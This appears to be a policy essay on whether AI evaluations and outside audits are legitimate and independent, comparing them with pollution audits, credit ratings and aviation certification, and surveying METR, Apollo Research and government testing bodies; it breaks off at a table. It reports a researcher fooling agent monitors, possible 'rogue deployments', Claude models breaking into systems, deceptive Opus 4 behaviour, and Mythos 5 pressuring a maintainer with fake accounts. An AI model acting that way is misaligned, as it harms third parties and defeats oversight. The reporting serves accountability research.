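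Most people can't assess an evaluation, but they can understand some tests better than others. Anyone can watch a film of a crash test and see the dummy's head hit the steering wheel. Drugs and cars also build up a record as people use them. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The public could see that the regulator had approved a harmful drug, and could weigh that failure against its successes. No comparable record exists for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and everyone hopes the failures that would create one never happen.

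A regulator can't be required to have a long record before it starts regulating, though. In 1938, the US Congress first required drug makers to show that their products were safe, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration had never judged drugs before they were sold. Its new power rested on a vote in Congress and an obvious danger, and evidence about its performance came later.

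The claim about interested experts is the most serious for AI, but drugs and cars show that a rule can be legitimate even when the testers have an interest in the result. Drug companies run their own trials, and their fees pay for much of the official review. But the regulator's staff receive the data on individual patients, can redo the analysis and can refuse approval. American car makers certify for themselves that their models meet federal safety standards. The government then buys and crash-tests some of the cars, and it can order a recall.

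Insurers, who pay when people get hurt, also fund their own crash tests. In 2012 their institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier, and just three of the first eleven models were rated acceptable or better. Outside testing also exposed cheating by Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

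In each case, someone who had nothing to gain from a good score, or something to gain from a bad one, could repeat the test. The sceptical argument is therefore strong against a law such as SB 53, which requires no outside testing, and weaker against the European rules, which usually require it.

### Companies and the language of standards

AI executives make similar comparisons. In 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that such comparisons give AI companies authority they haven't earned. In their reading, Amodei's testimony puts technical experts, many of them in industry, at the centre of AI policy and gives a reason to delay regulation.

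A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something. Experts in the field write it, usually through a recognised body with procedures for reaching consensus. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and ways of handling objections. Most industries agree on a standard first, then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs say that AI companies instead produce evaluations before anyone has agreed what a safe model is, then talk about the results as if a standard existed.

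Abdu and Jacobs give the example of OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and points to its work on child protection, bias and elections. Experts on children or elections might dispute what safety means in those areas, but a company that has built a test can present itself as the expert. They conclude that evaluations now provide legitimacy "in practice, not normatively", or, in the terms used above, descriptive but not normative legitimacy.

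Their evidence consists mostly of what companies and governments say, so it shows more about how the language works than about whom it has persuaded. Amodei's testimony also allows a more charitable reading, since he said the money was needed to make a testing and auditing regime effective. Abdu and Jacobs don't idealise standards. They note that powerful firms have pushed for complicated standards to keep out competitors, and that from about the 1980s small groups of companies began writing standards among themselves to avoid slower public deliberation.

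Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, go further and call the culture of AI benchmarks a source of injustice. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary practices can oppress people even when nobody intends it. Well-funded laboratories have the most influence over which benchmarks count, and smaller research groups must compete on those benchmarks or go unnoticed. Most popular language benchmarks measure performance in English, for instance, so work on less widely used languages brings little recognition.

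Branford and Kraft's argument is most relevant to regulation where it describes "epistemic powerlessness". Regulators, businesses and users rely on scores to make decisions, but they can't audit the tests or contest what the scores mean. Branford and Kraft cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI released o3, which it promoted using the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

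Branford and Kraft want regulators to require "true democratic oversight", with places where different groups can deliberate about evaluations and challenge decisions. They also want testing to be local, specific to each use and repeated over time. This approach suits a hospital chatbot, because patients and nurses know things about good care that a benchmark designer may not. It is less suited to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the harm could cross borders and discussing the tasks publicly might itself help an attacker. Even without seeing the tasks, people could still debate which threats to test for and how much risk to accept.

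### Elected thresholds and expert measurement

A natural reply to all these critics is that elected representatives should decide how much danger is acceptable, and experts should only measure whether a model exceeds that level. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni cite Scharpf's observation that advanced democracies already leave central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration to specialists. If delegation were illegitimate in itself, these arrangements would be illegitimate too.

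The division would improve on the American state laws. California's legislature defined what counts as a catastrophe but let each company set its own capability thresholds. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to it, could set those thresholds instead.

Experts have to decide what counts as evidence of danger before they can measure it. For decades, the standard dummy in American frontal crash tests represented a man of average size, so a car could score well while protecting smaller women less. This could happen even if engineers reported every result accurately, because it came from a choice about whose injuries to measure, which looked like a technical decision.

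The same problem arises with the scoring of an AI test. In an invented example, a legislature requires safeguards whenever a model at least doubles novices' scores on a weapons-planning task. The task has two parts, obtaining materials and producing the weapon. Novices with only the internet score 40% on materials and 10% on production, while novices with the model score 60% and 40%. Whether the law requires safeguards depends on how the testers weight the two parts.

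| Weight on materials / production | Internet only | With the model | Uplift | Safeguards required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 30% | 31% | 54% | 1.7 | No |
| 50% / 50% | 25% | 50% | 2.0 | Yes |
| 30% / 70% | 19% | 46% | 2.4 | Yes |

The legislature set the threshold, but whether the rule applies depends on the testers' weights. There may be good technical reasons for one set of weights, for example if novices usually fail at production. Where the evidence doesn't settle which weights to use, companies have an incentive to influence the choice. Esposito and Zhang show in a formal model that this incentive grows with the rewards attached to a score, and writing a test into law raises the stakes considerably. They add that a firm doesn't need to influence the weights if it can influence which questions go into the test.

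Experts also have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide. Anthropic could have done this in its bioweapons trial by giving officials the whole range of uplift that its results allowed and leaving the decision to them. That would have moved one important judgement to people who answer to voters, but experts would still have made earlier ones, such as who counts as a novice and whether a written plan is a fair substitute for laboratory work.

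A legislature could try to make these choices itself by writing the whole test into law, but models would soon become too capable for the test to measure, and developers could train models to pass it. Someone would have to keep replacing the tasks, making new value judgments each time.

Legislators can still control how experts make such choices. Abdu and Jacobs want experts in the relevant harm and representatives of the public to help agree on standards before anyone builds the evaluations. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the method, the evaluators' qualifications and the checks for contamination, but keeping the live questions secret because publication would spoil them. The European Union has done some of this. Independent experts drafted its Code of Practice with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

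## Does outside auditing make companies' claims more reliable?

Outside auditing makes a company's claims more reliable when the auditor gains nothing by pleasing the company. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of this conflict in an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

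### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm had to visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollution from its pipes and chimneys, and report to the state's pollution regulator. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it about $480 on average. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

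The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
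- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got $700 per audit and the most accurate half got $1,050.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants, which let the researchers compare what auditors reported under the old system with what was really there.

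The limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were over it. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors on both sides of the limit, so many auditors must have been choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

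Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the reform still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported readings within the limit 18 points less often at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

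Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. However, the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

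Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is because honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

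The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

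Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* lists random assignment, fees that plants can't negotiate, and random checks among the reform's features. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) later issued national rules that also assign auditors at random, but leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also let auditors take on work that a company assigns, which appears to conflict with random assignment.

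### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings through subscriptions. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, the agencies began charging the issuer, the party selling the bond, in 1970. In a 2003 letter quoted in a US Department of Justice document, Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, told its regulator that payment by issuers was an "intrinsic" conflict of interest that it had to manage.

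In the years before the crisis, Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's gave their top grade, AAA, to most of the value of a typical bundle of risky American mortgages. Starting in July 2007, they cut the vast majority of those AAA ratings to junk. The Senate report found that analysts at both agencies had seen the risks rising, but that accurate ratings would have slowed sales of the bundles and reduced the agencies' profits.

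That doesn't prove that the conflict caused the bad ratings, because honest analysts would have made mistakes too. They had little data on what happens when house prices fall nationwide. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate the explanations. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

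Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. According to Brattle's *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), it called for tighter regulation and more disclosure, and proposed to make agencies liable for wrong ratings. The Senate had also voted to have a board assign agencies to issuers, much as Gujarat assigned auditors to plants, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Agencies could now be sued over mistakes in ratings quoted in issuers' sales documents, so they refused to let issuers quote them, and the regulator agreed not to enforce its rule that some of those documents include ratings.

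### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both 737 Max crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Good Morning America quotes the House Transportation Committee's finding that Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, which spared the company closer FAA scrutiny and expensive pilot training. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by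 the FAA", in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

Delegation can't fully explain the 737 MAX crashes, because the FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation is more dangerous when the manufacturer also influences which parts the regulator reviews itself. The FAA could have examined MCAS closely, but it relied on Boeing to identify the systems that needed close examination. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both found the certification compliant, "but the problem was it was compliant and people died".

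A law passed in December 2020 kept delegation but requires the FAA to approve the employees who do the delegated work and manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. It also allows fines for managers who pressure those employees.

### Conditions for honest auditing

These cases suggest six questions to ask about any audit. The table gives the answers for the reformed system in Gujarat and for the two failures.

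| Question | Gujarat's reform | Credit ratings before 2008 | 737 MAX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the auditor? | A random draw | The issuer | Boeing, from its own staff |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The issuer | Boeing |
| Who rechecks the work? | Independent colleges | Mostly the agencies themselves | The FAA, too little |
| What can the auditor see? | The plant and its emissions | What the issuer supplies | Nearly everything, but the FAA saw much less |
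| What does a bad auditor lose? | Pay, and perhaps its licence | Little, since courts treated ratings as opinions | Little, while managers wanted a quick approval |
| Who sees the result? | The plant and the regulator | Everyone sees the grade | Pilots weren't told about MCAS |

An auditor who cares only about money will file a false report when *B* > *qL*, where *B* is what it gains by pleasing the client, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what it loses if caught. Suppose a false report is worth $500 in future business, and the auditor has a 2% chance of being caught and losing $2,000. The expected loss is only $40, so the auditor will file the false report.

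| System | Gain from lying | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client chooses, few checks | $500 | $40 | Yes |
| Client chooses, 20% chance of getting caught | $500 | $400 | Yes |
| Random assignment, few checks | $100 | $40 | Yes |
| Random assignment, 20% chance of getting caught | $100 | $400 | No |

The $100 represents a bribe, which a plant can still offer to an auditor it didn't choose. The numbers are invented, but Duflo and colleagues make the same argument about their reform. With checks alone, auditors still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and with random assignment alone, they can skip the work.

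Auditors' work can be rechecked even where companies choose their own auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a body that decides which firms may audit American public companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also want companies to stop choosing their own auditors, and propose public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business from mandatory audits, but the evidence from Gujarat supports their views on how auditors should be chosen and paid.

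The Gujarat reform reduced pollution without making audit reports public, since the regulator read them and could punish plants. Publication matters more where no official has that power, but a verdict published without explanation can mislead. Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to think a financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. They therefore want each AI audit report to state what the auditor examined, what the company withheld and how confident the auditor is.

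### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same spot and with the same equipment, so a large and consistent difference was good evidence that an auditor had cheated. AI testers have no comparable instrument, and a second tester may get a different score just by drawing out more of the model's abilities, as METR apparently did with an older Claude model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors lack generally accepted criteria detailed enough to apply.

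Carbon offsets may be a closer comparison. A company that sells credits for protecting a forest has to estimate how much of it loggers would otherwise have cut down, which it can't measure directly. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the former environmental official Cynthia Giles examined 95 projects known to have claimed too many credits. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reports that 21 of the 33 approved auditors had taken part in audits of these projects. Coglianese and Giles blame both financial incentives and an unconscious tendency to interpret unclear evidence in a client's favour, which can mislead even an honest auditor.

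Verra, the registry that had listed the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked the 95 from 2,485. The researchers reply that they only wanted to know whether a few bad auditors were responsible. Their figures suggest that the problem was widespread, but can't show how often auditors approve bad projects or how many they reject.

An AI auditor can still recheck some things objectively, by rerunning a company's test on the same version of the model with the same prompts and tools, and by reading the records of earlier runs. This would expose an invented or selectively reported score. It wouldn't show that the test measures the right ability, just as a perfect dust meter can't show that 150 milligrams is a safe limit. To check that, the auditor needs freedom to design its own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their questions and criteria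 before seeing any results.

AI auditors also need far more access than someone taking a sample from a chimney. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged that the top two levels weren't yet feasible.

People qualified to audit frontier AI are also scarce. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that would be audited. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let others take part if they disclose theirs. In other industries, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of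 its revenue. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. Few developers are at the frontier, so nearly all of them would have to use the same firm.

An audit of an AI system can go out of date faster than an audit of a textile plant's boiler, because the company can change the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use at any time. The AI Security Institute's first results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within a month, when a newer version did better. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to name the version and safeguards it covers and to lapse when these change significantly. Aviation has a similar rule, but AI auditors haven't agreed how large a change must be to count as significant.

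## Who checks frontier AI companies now, and how independent are they?

Outside organisations test many frontier models, but almost always by agreement with the company that made them. The best known are two private groups, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of the four can demand access to a model or stop its release. A company that dislikes their findings can ignore the findings and refuse access next time.

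### METR

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It lists donors including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of funders that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

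METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She listed these donations and the free model access as conflicting incentives.

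METR clarified that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits, as some people had thought. Under confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

By 2026 METR had much better access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents used inside those companies. METR tested each company's most capable internal models and saw some private information about how staff used them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR said the companies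 had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

During the pilot, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Current models would find this much harder because the monitors can read their reasoning. Had the monitors read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost at once. An outsider without access to internal systems couldn't have run this test.

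Even preparing material for an outsider can help a company find problems that its own checks missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company found a fourth in August, in transcripts that its search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

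### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, from evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The argument in this section rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the argument by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

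Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

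It is consistent to accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. A reassuring report would then lower the reader's estimate only to about 8%. If a method often misses danger, its reassuring reports are weak evidence, and most of the reader's confidence has to come from somewhere else. METR's confidence came from the limits of the models, and those limits shrink with each new release. In the spring METR had already warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

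The review was also light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and didn't examine the models or systems for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept its conclusions.

A company's power to veto a review causes a problem even when it goes unused, because readers never learn of the reviews a company has suppressed. If companies blocked the worst reviews, the published ones would be too favourable on average, even if every reviewer were honest. In this case Anthropic allowed a plainly unwelcome verdict to be published, which is some evidence that it wasn't using its veto this way.

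METR saw an internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of this, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how serious the examples are.

### More access and more redactions

On October 15, while that review was awaiting publication, Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs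 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto the team's publications, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is easier to question than METR's because it agreed in December 2025 to build a business around selling Claude to its clients.

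METR published the first results of the new arrangement on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which the company had recently revised. Crossing a threshold is supposed to oblige the company to do more, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed one. If METR doubts that decision, all it can do is say so publicly.

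A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

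The October review had little access and no redactions, while the November assessment had deep access but lost most of its best evidence to redaction. Some of this trade-off is hard to avoid, because the most revealing facts about a company's research are often the ones its rivals most want. But when the evidence can be interpreted in several ways, outside scientists need to see it to know whether METR interpreted it correctly.

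In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. In all three reviews, METR criticised the company's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. Outsiders cannot yet say how METR or Anthropic would act if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

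### Doubts about METR's independence

The sharpest attack on METR's role came from a blogger just after Amodei proposed, in September 2026, to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for these reasons:

- METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.
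- It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
- The free model use that METR accepts is worth millions of dollars.
- Some of its money may come indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving had paid for the programme. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.
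- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which no bank can do to its regulator.

The social ties are a weakness. American rules bar financial auditors from owning shares in a client and their close relatives from holding certain jobs there. They also require that a reasonable investor would consider the auditor impartial. A friendship with someone at the client wouldn't automatically break these rules, but a shared workplace and a history of living or working together might well lead a reasonable investor to doubt the auditor's impartiality. METR could reduce the problem by staffing each review with people who have no such ties, if it has enough of them.

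The argument about money is weaker. Gyges admits he can't prove that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR, and the donors named on METR's own list are varied enough that no single one obviously controls it. Free model use is harder to dismiss, because METR also uses the models for its other work, and a company could withdraw that benefit after a critical report. Access for testing is no more a payment than letting a safety inspector into a factory, since an evaluator can't test a model without using it.

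The number of staff matters less than it seems, because auditors everywhere work from samples. Six people can't read everything that Anthropic's agents do, but they can pick samples and inspect them without warning if the company's terms allow it. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is the hardest objection to answer. Removing METR would embarrass Anthropic, especially after it promised METR access, but a company facing a finding that could cost it billions might accept the embarrassment. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced that it would give up its veto, but the new terms don't remove this problem.

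*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests a partial remedy, though it doesn't respond to these charges. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to AI companies. She also thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, since the companies make few claims about losing control of AI that are precise enough to verify. METR came fairly close to her ideal in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, describing its methods in an appendix but withholding its prompts and code. The November assessment of Anthropic fell well short because of the redactions.

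### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is a London group that specialises in testing AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. It started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, some from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Like METR, it has no legal powers and tests unreleased models only when a developer invites it.

In its best-known evaluation, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model deceived people so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card in May 2025 and said it had since largely fixed the problem, which it traced partly to a fault in training. It released the final version. The episode shows that an outside tester's negative findings can be published, but the public learned of them from the developer's own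 document, alongside the developer's explanation of why they no longer applied.

Apollo also does research with the companies whose models it tests. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a method of training models to avoid covert actions. In their tests, it cut the rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo probably couldn't have done this work without OpenAI's help. But the work also gives Apollo a reason to want the method to succeed, which is awkward because Apollo may later have to judge a model trained with it.

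### The British and American testing bodies

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which provided £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. It therefore depends less on a company's goodwill than a small nonprofit does. But it still relies on companies to hand over their models before release, and they don't have to act on a bad result. The institute publishes many, but not all, of its findings, including its tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

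The institute's access can be unusually deep. In the summer of 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking, and deliberately gave it internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute published its own report of the incident on August 4. The report embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, so its publication is good evidence that neither could easily suppress an unwelcome result. The incident also shows that outside testing can put uninvolved people at risk.

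The institute has conflicting interests. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore how their models could improve public services. A sceptic might worry that ministers would prefer a mild report about a company whose investment they wanted. The institute also funds METR, so favourable verdicts from both are not fully independent of each other.

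The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Congress gave it up to $10 million the next year, a tiny fraction of the budgets of the companies it tests. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and also tasked it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the office that is supposed to find faults in American models is now also supposed to defend their makers abroad.

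The center tests American models through voluntary agreements, which can still help a company that wants to find its faults. In 2025 it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The center can test a model that anyone can download without asking permission, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a government publishes freely about a foreign rival's models but only by agreement about its own companies' unreleased ones, the public may get a lopsided picture even if each result is correct.

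### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is the most damaging known case of a hidden conflict of interest in AI testing. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions. Epoch AI mentioned none of this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about the funding. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

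Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner and admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to do so. It also arranged to keep the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 the following April, the model scored only about 10%. The December result came from a different version of the model, with more computing time and a different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. OpenAI's ownership of the problems was still a reason to ask whether it had, but for several weeks hardly anyone outside the two organisations knew about that ownership.

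Epoch AI now publishes the donations of $70,000 or more that it receives. The largest recent one listed in its *Funders* is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI therefore has some of the same financial ties that critics object to at METR. Its analysis of whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation was fairly balanced, and readers who distrust it can look up both the donors and the benchmark scores.

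### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced an agreement with AI executives on safety standards. Johnson called its commitments voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, did not.

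The accord provides for four layers of checks, but at first it had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Layer | What each company will do | Deadline |
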